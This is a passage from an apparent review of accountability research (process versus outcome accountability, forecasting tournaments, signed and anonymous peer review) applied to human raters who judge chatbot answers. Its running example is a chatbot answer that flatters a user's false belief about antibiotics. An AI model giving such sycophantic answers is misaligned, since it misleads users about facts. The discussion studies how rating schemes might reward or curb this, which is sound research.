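| Hours plus facts pointing the same way | 0.67 | 0.78 |

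Irrelevant facts roughly halved the influence of study hours on unaccountable participants and almost eliminated it for accountable ones. The result was very similar in a second task, which asked how likely a therapy patient was to be a child abuser. Participants' written thoughts show that they treated the irrelevant facts as evidence. One inferred from Robert's cheerfulness that he was superficial and so had poor grades, while another inferred from his tennis playing that he was energetic and so had good ones.

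Accountable people's predictions were no more moderate than other people's when they knew only the study hours, and were more extreme when they had additional good reasons. This suggests that they were not simply avoiding extreme predictions because those are harder to defend. They made more use of everything they read but did not become better at recognising what was useful.

Tetlock and Boettger raise an objection to their own reading of these results. People don't usually bring up irrelevant facts in ordinary conversation, so participants could reasonably suppose that the researchers had mentioned tennis for a reason, and those who expected an interview had more cause to find it. On this view, the dilution effect is partly a sensible response to an odd experiment. Tetlock and Boettger expect the effect to disappear when the extra facts, such as methane storms on Jupiter, are too remote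 for anyone to connect with grades.

The objection has less force for raters of AI outputs, because nobody selected the details of a chatbot's answer for their relevance to its accuracy. The answers about antibiotics might differ in length, headings, tone and the number of tips about rest and fluids. These differences don't bear on whether antibiotics cure colds, but a rater could cite any of them in a justification. If dilution carries over, a rater who expects to justify the rating might call B only slightly better than A, when they would otherwise have called it much better. That is a mistake if the task is to judge factual accuracy, but not if the rating is also meant to cover tone and layout.

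Accountability can also push people towards choices that are merely easy to defend. Tetlock and Mellers list several such effects, including a general dislike of risk and of gambles with unclear odds. They also cite research by Barber and colleagues, which found that investment clubs favoured shares that came with a good reason to buy them, such as a company's place on a list of admired firms, more than individual investors did. Those reasons did not lead to better returns. A rater who expects to justify a rating might similarly prefer the answer with more citations or caveats, because a reviewer is unlikely to complain about either.

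### Experienced staff and workplace ratings

Most of these experiments used students and invented cases. Schillemans (2022), in *Accountability and the Quality of Regulatory Judgment Processes*, adapted the murder trial for people who make official judgments. The 248 participants were 86 students, 77 professional regulators, and 85 judges and other legal professionals. They read 18 pieces of evidence, half of them incriminating, about the head of a bankrupt semi-public organisation. They then estimated how likely it was that mismanagement had occurred.

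Accountability had no effect on the students or the regulators. Discussions afterwards suggested that some of them had missed or ignored the notice that someone would assess their judgments. Schillemans made accountability harder to overlook for the legal professionals, some of whom expected to explain themselves face to face to colleagues and professors. Those participants recalled more of the evidence correctly and made fewer errors than the others, but they were no more likely to weigh the two sides against each other in writing. An employer who mentions quality review only once, in a part of the rating guide that is easy to miss, may also see no effect.

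In the first two samples, almost half of the regulators recalled the evidence without a mistake, compared with 8% of the students. But the most recent evidence swayed both groups, and it swayed the regulators slightly more despite their professional experience. Schillemans acknowledges that the regulators may have been more accurate because the case was familiar.

In the simulated meeting described in *Do the Right Thing*, advertising staff first judged 12 advertisements privately, then saw research data and predicted how much consumers would like each one. Accountable research and account staff gave the data more weight than their unaccountable colleagues did, while accountable creative staff gave it less. Each group relied more on what its own supervisors were likely to favour, which was numbers for research and account staff and personal judgment for creative staff.

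These professionals did avoid one of the accountable students' mistakes, which was trying to use every irrelevant fact about Robert. When the research was a poor guide, accountable professionals relied more on their own judgment. But accountability also made them more confident whether or not their predictions were accurate, while it made the students predicting Robert's grades less confident. An employer therefore shouldn't take an accountable rater's confidence as a sign of accuracy.

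Research on workplace appraisals comes closer to AI rating, because participants watch someone perform a task and score the performance, and researchers compare their scores with a standard. In *The social context of accountability*, 191 women rated an interviewer, and half of them heard that a supervisor had given the interviewer a poor rating. Accountable raters who had heard this gave lower ratings than the other groups, and the overall level of their ratings was less accurate. Raters who heard the supervisor's view but were not accountable did not show the same drop. The experiment on political issues had no such group, so this result is better evidence of conformity.

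The same study did not find the benefit that Tetlock's theory predicts. Accountable raters who did not know the supervisor's view did not think in more complex ways, and they were no better at telling the interviewer's strengths from weaknesses. Among raters who knew the supervisor's view, expecting feedback on their reasons, combined with a possible reward for accuracy, prevented a decline in the quality of their thinking. This effect was not among the study's hypotheses.

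In *Making raters more accountable for their performance ratings*, a 1993 Virginia Tech dissertation, undergraduates expected to defend their ratings to one of their own professors. Results from an added control group cast doubt on Tetlock's conclusions about how accountability changes people's decisions. Schillemans cites Mero and Motowidlo's *Effects of Rater Accountability on the Accuracy and the Favorability of Performance* (1995), which studied 247 undergraduates over two sessions, as evidence that accountability can improve accuracy.

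Fredholm also found an improvement. Participants watched a recorded lecture and expected to meet the teaching assistant who had given it. Some also expected a supervisor to review their ratings, and others expected to explain the ratings to that supervisor in person. The more accountable they were to the supervisor, the closer their ratings were to the standard overall and the more accurate they were about the lecturer's behaviour. A plausible explanation is that raters who have to face only the person they are judging go easy on that person, and a supervisor gives them a reason not to. Paid raters of AI outputs don't have to face a person they have judged, so they have less of this leniency to correct. Users who rate replies to their own questions may be more like Fredholm's participants, though they would be sparing themselves rather than someone else.

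The systematic review in *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability* finds that accountability has many desirable effects on individual decisions, but cautions that results from behavioural experiments do not always apply to public administration. According to Schillemans, about 83% of the research reviewed took place in laboratories and 73% used student samples, and the effects were consistently larger for students than for professionals. This is a reason to expect smaller benefits among experienced raters. Schillemans also reports that the most common effect was that people took longer to decide, but spending more time on a rating is not in itself a benefit.

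### A rater who has read the guidelines

Tetlock's theory makes different predictions for raters who know their audience's view and raters who don't. Developers usually give raters written guidelines, so raters know part of that view. They may learn from the guidelines that the company wants helpful and honest answers, but not which answer about antibiotics the reviewer would choose. Participants who expected a liberal listener knew much more, because they had heard that person's views on the issues they were about to discuss.

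The effect of knowing the guidelines depends on which qualities raters are told to prefer. A rater can satisfy a preference for warmth without checking any facts, but knowing that the audience wants accuracy gives the rater a reason to find out, for example, whether antibiotics work on colds. This is different from knowing what the audience believes.

Raters may also guess at preferences that the guidelines leave out. They might think that a company in a competitive market wants pleasant answers, or that it wants corrections because they have read about a scandal over flattery. A second pair of answers makes the contrast clearer. Suppose another user with a cold says, correctly, that antibiotics probably won't help. One answer agrees and explains why, while the other raises needless objections. The table shows what Tetlock's theory would predict for accountable raters, although none of these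 experiments tested it on chatbot answers.

| What the rater thinks the developer wants | User wrongly expects antibiotics to work | User rightly doubts that they will |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeable answers | Leans towards the agreeing answer, which is wrong | Leans towards the agreeing answer, which is right |
| Corrections | Leans towards the correction, which is right | Leans towards the needless objection, which is wrong |
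| The rater can't tell | Checks, and chooses the correction if able to establish the facts | Checks, and chooses agreement if able to establish the facts |

The same accountability could therefore make raters reward sycophancy more or less, depending on what they guess their employer wants. Tetlock and Mellers similarly worry that intelligence analysts may themselves become sycophants if politicians have too much power over them.

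Even a fall in sycophantic ratings would not prove that raters had become more accurate. Tetlock and Mellers describe three forecasters who are equally good at recognising countries that are developing nuclear weapons but differ in how readily they raise the alarm. The forecaster who raises it most readily misses the fewest weapons programmes but wrongly accuses the most countries. Similarly, if an employer announces a campaign against flattery, raters may penalise agreement more often, even when the user is right. Gold questions would reveal this only if some of them featured users who are right.

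Raters may not stay ignorant of the reviewer's views either. Participants in the experiments expected a single conversation with a stranger, but paid raters may get weeks of feedback and learn a little more about the reviewer's taste from each rejected rating. In a 1985 essay, Tetlock recommended more research on an arrangement in which advisers from different parts of an organisation argue opposing cases while its leaders keep their own views to themselves. An employer could adopt part of this by telling raters that they may have to defend their factual claims, but not telling them which answers the company prefers. However, the less an employer reveals, the more raters have to interpret the criteria for themselves, and two careful raters may then disagree because they interpreted the criteria differently.

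## Experiments comparing accountability for process with accountability for results

A reviewer can ask how a rater reached a decision or check whether the decision was right. Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared these two kinds of accountability in *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality* (1996). Their participants judged other people's attitudes and expressed their judgments as probabilities.

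People accountable for their process used more of the information they were given. This helped when the information was relevant, but they also paid more attention to irrelevant details, as accountable students did with Robert's tennis playing. People accountable for outcomes made less accurate judgments, which showed more scatter, or variation unrelated to the truth.

Scatter in probability estimates worsens their Brier score, a common measure of error. For a yes-or-no question, one version of the score squares the error in the probability given to each answer and adds the two, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. Someone who always gives the true answer a probability of 70% scores 0.18. Someone who alternates between 50% and 90% also gives it 70% on average, but has an average score of 0.26.

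Siegel-Jacobs and Yates compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure without explaining how to succeed. However, process accountability did not improve overall accuracy in their experiments, as Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017) point out in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*. It only made people's probabilities more realistic in the first experiment, and only made people better at telling true cases from false ones in the second.

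Pressure for results can also lead people to abandon a method that works. De Langhe's *Contingencies* (2011) describes an experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which participants guessed from three course grades whether a student had graduated with honours. The researchers gave them a simple rule and told them it would be right 70% of the time. Participants offered a reward for accuracy departed from the rule more often than the others and guessed less accurately.

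### Adding up features or judging them together

De Langhe and two colleagues suspected that the advantage of process accountability depended on the task. In their first experiment, 131 students predicted how popular mobile phones would be with elderly customers. The phones differed in colour, shape and number of buttons. Students made 120 predictions and saw the correct figure after each one. Some expected to be interviewed about how they had made their predictions, while the rest expected to be judged only on their accuracy.

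In one version of the task, the three features added 3, 2 and 1 points to a phone's popularity, regardless of its other features. In the other version, the value of a feature depended on which others the phone had. The first feature raised popularity from 1 to 7 on a phone that had neither of the other two, but lowered it from 7 to 1 on a phone that had both. Giving each feature a fixed weight is little use in that version, and people do better by remembering similar phones.

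Students accountable for their process made smaller errors than those accountable for their outcomes when the features' effects added up, but the groups did not reliably differ when the features interacted. A second experiment, with 87 students, found the same pattern. In its additive version, the typical error on a scale from 0 to 10 was 2.46 points under process accountability and 2.73 under outcome accountability, and only students with lower scores on a reasoning test benefited. In a third experiment, with 86 students and only an additive task, the errors were 1.38 under process accountability and 1.71 under outcome accountability. De Langhe also fitted mathematical models to these students' predictions and found that process accountability led the less analytically minded students to rely more on weighing the features.

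*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) overstates De Langhe's result. It says that outcome accountability improved performance when features interacted, but De Langhe found no significant difference in that case.

Judging sycophancy resembles the interacting version. Agreement counts in an answer's favour if the user is right about antibiotics and against it if the user is wrong, so a rater who gives agreement a fixed weight will misjudge one of these cases. If De Langhe's findings carry over, asking raters how they decided might help them combine separate qualities, such as clarity and completeness, but do little to help them judge sycophancy. Raters have an advantage over the students because their guidelines can state the rule, but they still have to find out whether the user is right.

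De Langhe's experiments had no group of students who weren't held accountable, so the differences could mean that process accountability helped, that outcome accountability hurt, or both.

### Twenty explanations in 250 judgments

Hoffmann and colleagues included people who did not have to justify anything. In their first experiment, 144 participants learned to estimate how poisonous bugs were from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. The effect of each feature depended on the others. In the second experiment, 110 participants judged similar bugs, but the effects of the features added up.

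Everyone made 250 practice judgments and saw the right answer after each. One group also had to explain 20 of these judgments in writing, clearly enough for another person to reproduce them. Its members could not predict which 20, so they had a reason to think about their method throughout. In the first experiment, another group had to state how much poison each feature contributed, but did not have to justify the figures.

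Participants then judged new bugs without feedback. The table shows their typical errors in milligrams per litre, on a scale from 0 to 50.

| Task | Had to justify | Had to state contributions | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features interact | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.5 |
| Features add up | 6.2 | – | 5.8 |

Participants who had to justify their judgments did slightly worse in both experiments, but the differences were too small to be good evidence of harm. The evidence against a benefit was stronger, since the test results in the additive task were about 11 times as probable if justification had no effect as if it improved accuracy. Justification also did not change how people approached the task. The researchers classified 43 of the 55 participants who had to justify their judgments as weighing the features, compared with 48 of the 55 who did not.

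Having to explain a judgment made people less sure of it. They expected their errors to be roughly a fifth of a standard deviation larger on the judgments they had to explain than on those immediately before and after. This doubt did not make them more accurate. People who gave reasons more often, or gave more informative ones, were not noticeably more accurate than the rest.

Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may have looked good in earlier experiments because outcome accountability did harm. That would fit the scatter Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found, but it fits less well with a 1992 experiment by Ashton, which De Langhe cites, in which professional auditors judged the quality of company bonds more accurately when they had to justify their judgments.

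The demand for reasons may also have been too weak or rewarded the wrong thing. Participants were more likely to win a €50 voucher the closer another person came to reproducing their judgment, even if that judgment was wrong. This rewarded clear explanations more than accurate ones. Everyone also earned money for accuracy, so even the comparison group was partly accountable for outcomes. The null result therefore shows that occasional explanations add little when people already have feedback and a financial reason to be right. It is weaker evidence about raters who never learn the correct answer.

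### Ten months of forecasting

These experiments were too short to show whether people adapt to a system of accountability. A US intelligence research agency sponsored a geopolitical forecasting tournament that ran from August 2014 to June 2015. Tetlock and Mellers were among the researchers. The 1,850 participants could forecast up to 137 events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015, and revise each forecast until its question closed.

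The researchers trained the participants for 90 minutes in good forecasting practice, such as looking up how often similar events had happened before, then randomly assigned them to one of three scoring systems. Under outcome accountability, only accuracy counted. Under process accountability, half the score came from habits that had correlated with accuracy in earlier years, such as revising forecasts often and linking to sources. The other half came from other forecasters' ratings of the participants' written explanations. A hybrid system gave equal weight to outcome and process.

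The table shows the Brier score of each group's averaged forecasts (lower is better) and how often a participant's explanation led a reader to revise a forecast.

| Accountability | Brier score | Explanations that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |
| None (separate group) | 0.41 | – |

Someone who gave the right answer a probability of 63% on every yes-or-no question would score about 0.28, and someone who gave it 59% would score about 0.33. The gap between outcome and process accountability widened over the season. It was 0.018 points among individual forecasters, smaller than the gap between the group averages, and it disappeared on another measure of individual error.

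People under process accountability, who expected others to judge their reasoning, wrote more persuasive explanations. When readers revised a forecast, it became more accurate 85% of the time, and the gain was about the same whichever group the writer belonged to. Process accountability therefore spread useful information to more readers without making each explanation more useful. The hybrid group was nearly as persuasive as the process group and, among individuals, about as accurate as the outcome group.

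Part of the advantage of outcome accountability may have come from better feedback. Participants in that group saw their accuracy scores whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. Those accountable for process learned how their questions turned out but did not receive a detailed breakdown of their accuracy until the season ended. An employer could give raters accuracy feedback without attaching consequences to it, but the tournament doesn't show how much feedback alone would improve accuracy.

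The score of 0.41 for unaccountable forecasters is weaker evidence because the researchers recruited them separately and gave them no training or feedback. Training probably doesn't explain the gap, since outcome-accountable forecasters scored 0.28 with training and 0.27 without. But the researchers had no similar comparison for feedback or recruitment, and they acknowledge that the groups were poorly matched.

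In all three groups, forecasters who reported using the recommended methods were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. This should worry employers who want to score raters on following good practice, because a practice that good forecasters choose for themselves may be less useful to people who adopt it for the sake of a score. In a separate prediction task, Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (*Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, 2017) found that process accountability encouraged people to stick too closely to the rules.

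### Pooling the experiments

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments from seven publications, including the forecasting tournament. It expressed each result as a difference in standard deviations. A positive number means that people performed better under process accountability than under outcome accountability, and a negative number means the reverse.

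The pooled difference was −0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.21 to 0.03), so neither kind of accountability was reliably better overall. However, results differed widely between experiments. I², which estimates the share of variation between results beyond what chance would produce, was 96%, so the experiments were evidently not all measuring the same effect.

Sharon and colleagues tried to explain the disagreement by task complexity. Outcome accountability was better by 0.48 standard deviations in the six experiments they classed as complex, while process accountability was better by 0.96 in the three they classed as simple. They suggest that examining one's own reasoning takes mental effort, which people can spare on a simple task but not on a demanding one.

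The evidence for this pattern is weaker than it looks. I² was 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones, so complexity doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Two reviewers scored each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity. Under the published rule, a task needed an average of at least 2 to count as complex, but no task scored above 1 on any aspect. The classification seems to have used the total instead. It also counted De Langhe's phone task as complex. Outcome accountability is supposed to work better on complex tasks, but De Langhe found process accountability better or no worse.

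The table of sample sizes also appears to contain an error. It lists 207 and 215 participants for the forecasting tournament, and the same numbers for the second of two experiments on a computer simulation of decision-making. The printed rows add up to 1,362 people, but the article gives a total of 1,080. If the total and the other rows are correct, the second simulation experiment had 140 participants instead of 422. Another row lists 80 people under outcome accountability and none under process accountability, which can't be right for a comparison of the two. These may only be printing errors, but if the wrong numbers entered the calculation, they would have affected how much weight each experiment received.

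The pooled experiments also measured different kinds of performance. One counted how many ideas people produced and another added up the costs of a negotiated contract, neither of which tests accurate judgment. Sharon and colleagues had to leave out Siegel-Jacobs and Yates because the article did not report the necessary figures. Every pooled comparison was between process and outcome accountability, so the analysis can't show whether either is better than no accountability.

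### What counts as a result in rating

In the tournament, events eventually settled every question. An employer can hold raters accountable for outcomes in the same way only if someone can establish the right answer, as is possible for the antibiotics pair, many mathematical problems, and computer code that comes with tests. But outcome accountability is often easiest to arrange when a program can check the answer automatically, and in those cases the developer has less need of human raters.

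When there is no established answer, employers may use someone else's opinion as the "outcome", and psychologists have done the same. Patil and colleagues note in their 2014 review that "outcome" in earlier experiments could mean matching a statistical model's predictions, the judgments of supposed experts, the views of team members, or the reactions of people affected by the decision. All but the first reward people for anticipating what somebody else thinks. The next table applies this to the antibiotics pair, where answer A is friendly but false and answer B is correct.

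| What the employer treats as the right result | How a rater scores well |
|---|---|
| A verified medical answer | Choose B |
| A supervisor's verdict | Predict the supervisor's choice, which may be A if the supervisor values warmth |
| The choice of most other raters | Predict the majority's choice, which may be A if most raters share the user's mistake |
| The user's reaction | Probably choose A, which tells the user what they hoped to hear |

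The rater's score depends on the truth only in the first row. In the other rows, outcome accountability encourages raters to conform, as Tetlock predicted people would when they know what their audience thinks. An employer might see agreement rise and conclude that ratings had become more accurate, when raters had only become better at predicting one another or their supervisor. Gold questions avoid this problem if their answers are correct, while paying raters for agreeing with one another makes it worse if they share a bias.

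A reviewer can hold raters accountable for their process without knowing the right answer, for example by asking whether a rater looked up what antibiotics do. But the version of process accountability an employer would use may differ from the one that worked in the laboratory. Patil and colleagues point out that participants in most experiments did not know what their evaluators would consider a good procedure, so they had to think of one that would stand up to any reasonable objection. Organisations usually have established procedures, and raters with detailed guidelines could satisfy a reviewer by citing the right clause, whether or not it had guided their choice.

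The tone of a request for reasons may also matter. Patil and colleagues suspect that process accountability helped in the laboratory partly because it conveyed respect. Participants accountable for their process usually expected an interview about their thinking, which could suggest that the researchers valued their contribution. Those accountable for outcomes often got only a bonus for good results or a chance to explain why they had failed. A small change of wording can turn a polite request into a demand. If Patil and colleagues are right, a vendor who demands reasons from raters under threat of dismissal shouldn't expect the same benefit as a researcher who seems curious about their thinking.

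An employer could also combine the two, checking results on tasks with known answers and asking raters about their process on the rest. The hybrid group's performance in the tournament is encouraging, but its members were accountable for both on every question. Here, each rating would get only one kind of check, and raters who could tell which tasks had known answers might be careful only on those.

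## Trials of named and anonymous raters

Naming raters or keeping them anonymous takes almost no staff time, unlike reading their reasons or checking their results. Psychologists have tested how being identifiable affects people's effort and independence, and medical journals have run randomised trials in which some reviewers signed their reports and others stayed anonymous. Peer reviewers resemble raters of AI outputs more than most laboratory participants do, because they read long technical texts and recommend a verdict. But unlike those raters, they judge the work of colleagues, who may bear a grudge.

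### Effort and conformity in the laboratory

The case for naming raters starts with social loafing, people's tendency to make less effort in a group than alone. In 1981, Williams, Harkins and Latané asked people to cheer as loudly as they could. People cheered louder when they believed the experimenters could measure each person than when they believed only the group's total noise would count. Sedikides and colleagues cite this study among several in which identifiable people behaved less selfishly.

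Raters can easily loaf, since each label is one of many thousands. A rater who believes that nobody can trace a label may click on whichever answer comes first. This adds the random error that Liu and colleagues model, and naming raters might remove some of it.

Anonymity looks better in a 1955 experiment by Deutsch and Gerard. Participants judged which of several lines matched another in length, after learning that the rest of the group had chosen a wrong one. They repeated the wrong answer more often when they spoke face to face than when they pressed a button in private, though some gave it even in private. Deutsch and Gerard distinguished normative influence, which comes from wanting to meet other people's expectations, from informational influence, which comes from treating their answers as evidence. Anonymity weakens normative influence but has much less effect on informational influence,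 because a rater who sees that four colleagues chose answer A may believe that A is right.

The two results are compatible because the audiences differed. The experimenters in the cheering study wanted effort and had no opinion for participants to copy, while the people judging lines knew the group's opinion, which was wrong. An employer may want effort from raters and also favour a particular answer, so naming raters could make them try harder but also push them towards that answer.

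Sedikides and colleagues tested whether students who had to defend their essay grades by name graded themselves lower because they were deferring to an expert. In the second experiment, some of the 82 students had a high-school pupil on a work placement as their reader instead of an expert. Accountable students still graded themselves lower than anonymous ones (7.71 versus 9.43 on the 11-step scale), and the reader's expertise did not reliably change the gap. Neither reader had any power over the students.

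The fourth experiment varied how critical the reader seemed. Some students heard that the reader was very judgemental, would examine every sentence, and would record an impression of the essay in a notebook. Others heard that the reader was relaxed and would avoid forming any impression. Identifiable students who expected to defend their grades gave themselves an average of 6.37 when the reader was judgemental and 7.78 when the reader was relaxed. Anonymous students gave themselves an average of 8.08 even when the reader was judgemental.

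On this evidence, naming people has little effect unless they also expect somebody to judge what they did. Attaching an account number to ratings may not make raters more careful if no reviewer looks it up. The lower grades weren't necessarily more accurate, but they show that naming raters can change their ratings even when the audience can't punish anyone.

### Signed reviews at medical journals

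When a scientist submits a paper to a journal, the editor usually sends it to specialists, who point out its faults and recommend whether to publish it. Traditionally, the scientist isn't told who these reviewers are. Signing their reviews might make reviewers more careful, or it might make them soften their criticism to avoid giving offence. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999) raised both possibilities in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* and tested them at the BMJ, a general medical journal.

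The researchers sent each of 125 papers to two reviewers and asked one of the two, chosen at random, for permission to reveal their name to the paper's authors. Two editors, who didn't know which reviewers had agreed to be named, then scored each review from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, such as whether the reviewer had discussed the paper's methods and supported criticisms with evidence. The researchers had decided in advance that a difference of 0.4 points would matter to an editor.

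*Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* (Bruce, Chauvin and colleagues, 2016) collected this trial and six other randomised trials of open review. In one, the British Journal of Psychiatry randomised 408 reviews by people who had agreed in advance to let it reveal their names. In another, the journal of the Danish Medical Association obtained 364 reviews from pairs of reviewers, one named and one anonymous.

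A second BMJ trial, *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted on the web* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010), tested how the prospect of a larger audience affected reviewers. The journal's reviewers already normally signed the reports that authors received. The researchers warned some reviewers that anyone might be able to read their signed report on the journal's website. The analysis covered 471 papers.

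In the table, the first figure in each pair belongs to the more exposed reviewers.

| Trial | Who could learn the reviewer's name | Quality, out of 5 | Recommended rejection | Minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BMJ, 1999 | Authors v only the journal | 3.09 v 3.06 | 44% v 49% | No reliable difference |
| British Journal of Psychiatry, 2000 | Authors v only the journal | 3.35 v 3.14 | 18% v 33% | 123 v 99 |
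| Danish journal, 2012 | Authors v only the journal | 3.34 v 3.28 | 2.5% v 15% | – |
| BMJ, 2010 | Possibly anyone v only the authors | 3.40 v 3.36 | 38% v 43% | 182 v 157 |

All four trials found slightly higher review quality among the more exposed reviewers, but only the psychiatry trial found a statistically reliable difference, about half the size editors would notice. The two BMJ trials were large enough to rule out a difference of 0.4. Bruce and colleagues pooled the trials that compared named with anonymous reviewers and found that naming improved quality by 0.14 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.24), or roughly a tenth of a point given the spread of scores in these trials.

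Naming had a larger effect on verdicts. The more exposed reviewers recommended rejection less often in all four trials, although the difference in each BMJ trial could easily be chance. Rejection rates vary between journals partly because the forms offered different options. Bruce and colleagues estimated that the odds of recommending rejection were 0.56 times as high for named reviewers as for anonymous ones (0.33 to 0.94), so if anonymous reviewers recommended rejecting 33% of papers, named ones would recommend rejecting about 22%. The size of this effect varied considerably between trials. In the Danish trial, for example, named reviewers seldom recommended outright rejection, but their average recommendation was not reliably more favourable.

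Signing may have made reviewers too lenient, or it may have made them fairer, since a reviewer who has to sign may think twice before dismissing a rival's work. Bruce and colleagues point out that none of the trials checked whether a recommendation to reject was related to the quality of the published study, so a shift in verdicts could be a gain or a loss in accuracy.

Named reviewers may also work longer. They took about 24 minutes longer in the psychiatry trial, though only around half of the reviewers reported their times, and 25 minutes longer in the second BMJ trial. The first BMJ trial found no such increase, and the pooled estimate was compatible with no effect. Bruce and colleagues are inconsistent on this point, as their discussion lists longer reviewing times among the effects of open review. In the trials where named reviewers took longer, editors saw little or no improvement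 in the reviews.

### Did signing help reviewers find errors?

Even a reliable gain in quality scores would not show that reviews had become more accurate. In their 1999 paper, van Rooyen and colleagues warn that the scoring scheme covers the content and tone of a review but does not measure whether its comments are correct. A reviewer could earn a high score with a report that is courteous and detailed but wrong. An employer who grades raters' written reasons on a similar scheme would have the same problem.

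A 1998 trial by Godlee and two colleagues came closer to testing accuracy. They sent BMJ reviewers a paper containing deliberate errors, which made it a kind of gold question, and received 221 reports. Some reviewers had to sign their reports and others did not, and within each group only some knew who the authors were. Reviewers who signed noticed an average of 1.7 weaknesses if they didn't know the authors' names and 1.8 if they did. Anonymous reviewers averaged 2.1 and 1.9, respectively. These differences were not statistically significant, so the trial provides no evidence that naming reviewers helps them find mistakes.

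### Authors as judges of their reviewers

The BMJ trials also produced some unplanned evidence about flattery. Editors and the papers' authors both scored the reviews, and the authors did so before they learned whether the journal would publish their work. In the 1999 trial, authors gave an average of 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to reviews that recommended rejection. Editors gave the same two groups 3.14 and 3.04, a difference that could be due to chance. The second trial showed the same pattern, with authors scoring reviews that recommended rejection 0.6 points lower than editors did.

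The authors were much like users who rate a chatbot's answer to their own question. They seem to have marked reviewers down for disagreeing with them, although an author may sometimes have spotted a bad criticism that the editors missed. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that raters reward sycophancy more when they judge answers to their own prompts.

In one of the Danish results, authors preferred the named reviewer's report on their paper to the anonymous one by 55% to 36%, while editors saw no difference in quality. But named reviewers were much less likely to reject the paper outright, so the authors may have preferred their reports for being kinder.

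### Reviewers who refuse to be named

Naming reviewers changes who agrees to review. In the first BMJ trial, 35% of the reviewers asked to be named declined, compared with 23% of those who could stay anonymous. The confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.2 to 24 percentage points, so the true effect could be trivial or very large. Nine of the 44 who declined in the named group said they did so mainly because they opposed open review.

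The refusal figures from the other trials are harder to interpret. At the British Journal of Psychiatry, 76% of the 322 reviewers on the journal's list agreed to take part, 11% refused and the rest did not reply. In the second BMJ trial, 55% of the reviewers approached declined, but before learning whether their own report might appear online. Most of the reviewers the journal approached first said they were too busy or never answered.

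Naming raters can look more effective than it is if the weaker ones refuse to be named and leave. The psychiatry journal also scored 57 reviews by people who had refused to take part in the trial, and these averaged 2.78, compared with 3.14 for anonymous reviews by participants. If a quarter of a journal's reviewers wrote reviews of that lower standard and all of them left when signing became compulsory, the average would rise by 0.09 points without anybody taking more care. If an AI company began naming its raters and the quality of their work improved, it would need to check whether the same people had improved or the weaker ones had left.

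Voluntary signing also makes it hard to tell whether being named makes reviewers more thorough. *The academic impact of Open Science* (2025), a review of research on open practices in science, describes an analysis of journals that let reviewers choose whether to sign their reports. Signed reports were 15% longer on average, but reviewers who have written a thorough report may be more willing to sign it.

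Selection also limits what the second BMJ trial can show. All its reviewers had already accepted that authors would know their names, and van Rooyen and colleagues acknowledge that people willing to join such a study may be unusually careful reviewers. A warning about publication might have had more effect on reviewers who declined to take part.

### Names among fellow reviewers

Raters who disagree about an answer sometimes discuss it, with or without knowing each other's identities. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on Anonymizing Reviewers to Each Other*, Rastogi, Song and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of hiding names in discussions among peer reviewers at UAI 2022, an AI conference. Three or four reviewers normally assessed each paper independently, then discussed it in an online forum. The researchers randomly assigned papers and reviewers to discussions that either showed reviewers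 one another's names or hid them. In both conditions, the meta-reviewer overseeing the discussion knew the reviewers' names, and the paper's authors did not.

To measure the influence of seniority, the researchers looked at papers that had both senior reviewers, such as professors, and junior ones, such as doctoral students. For each paper, they identified the reviewer whose original score was closest to the final decision. This was the reviewer with the highest score if the conference accepted the paper, and the one with the lowest if it rejected the paper.

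| Outcome | Names visible | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Decision closest to senior reviewers only | 50% | 40% |
| Decision closest to junior reviewers only | 25% | 29% |
| Posts per paper by each senior reviewer | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Posts per paper by each junior reviewer | 0.57 | 0.58 |

Decisions followed senior reviewers more often when names were visible (p = 0.04), likely because reviewers gave more weight to an opinion when they could see that a professor held it. Senior reviewers posted less often under their own names, and hiding names did not lead junior reviewers to post more, so the amount each group posted doesn't explain the difference. The meta-reviewers knew everyone's seniority in both conditions, so their own deference to professors probably doesn't explain it either.

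Rastogi and colleagues call senior reviewers' influence undue, which their evidence doesn't establish. Senior reviewers may know more, in which case deferring to them would improve decisions. The conference accepted almost the same share of papers in both conditions, and the trial had no independent measure of which papers deserved acceptance. In AI rating, the value of deferring to senior raters would depend on whether their seniority reflects relevant expertise. Raters would be sensible to defer to a doctor about antibiotics, but not to a colleague who has merely worked for the vendor longest.

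Hiding names did not make reviewers ruder. A language model scored the politeness of their posts at 3.73 out of 5 when names were hidden and 3.71 when they were visible. In a survey that fewer than a quarter of reviewers answered, those who could see names reported feeling slightly more comfortable expressing an opinion than those who could not, though the difference could be due to chance. When asked about conference policy in general, respondents leaned slightly towards hiding names and ranked reviewers' safety in expressing opinions as the most important consideration.

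Hiding raters' names also leaves their opinions visible. Rastogi and colleagues describe an experiment by Teplitskiy and others in which reviewers saw invented scores from fictitious colleagues. The reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time and were much more likely to lower a high score than to raise a low one. But an experiment by Stelmakh and others found no sign that reviewers follow whoever speaks first in a discussion. Whether reviewers conform therefore seems to depend on how they encounter one another's views, and anonymous raters could still copy a verdict shown on their screen.

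Bruce and colleagues' review includes two trials from the late 1990s, one at the BMJ and one in India, that revealed reviewers' names to a fellow reviewer but not to the authors. In the BMJ trial, this improved the quality of reviews slightly, by less than editors would notice. Reviewers in that trial did not have to settle a disagreement with the other reviewer, so it tested the effect of being known to a peer without the pressure of a debate.

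### When reviewers lose their anonymity

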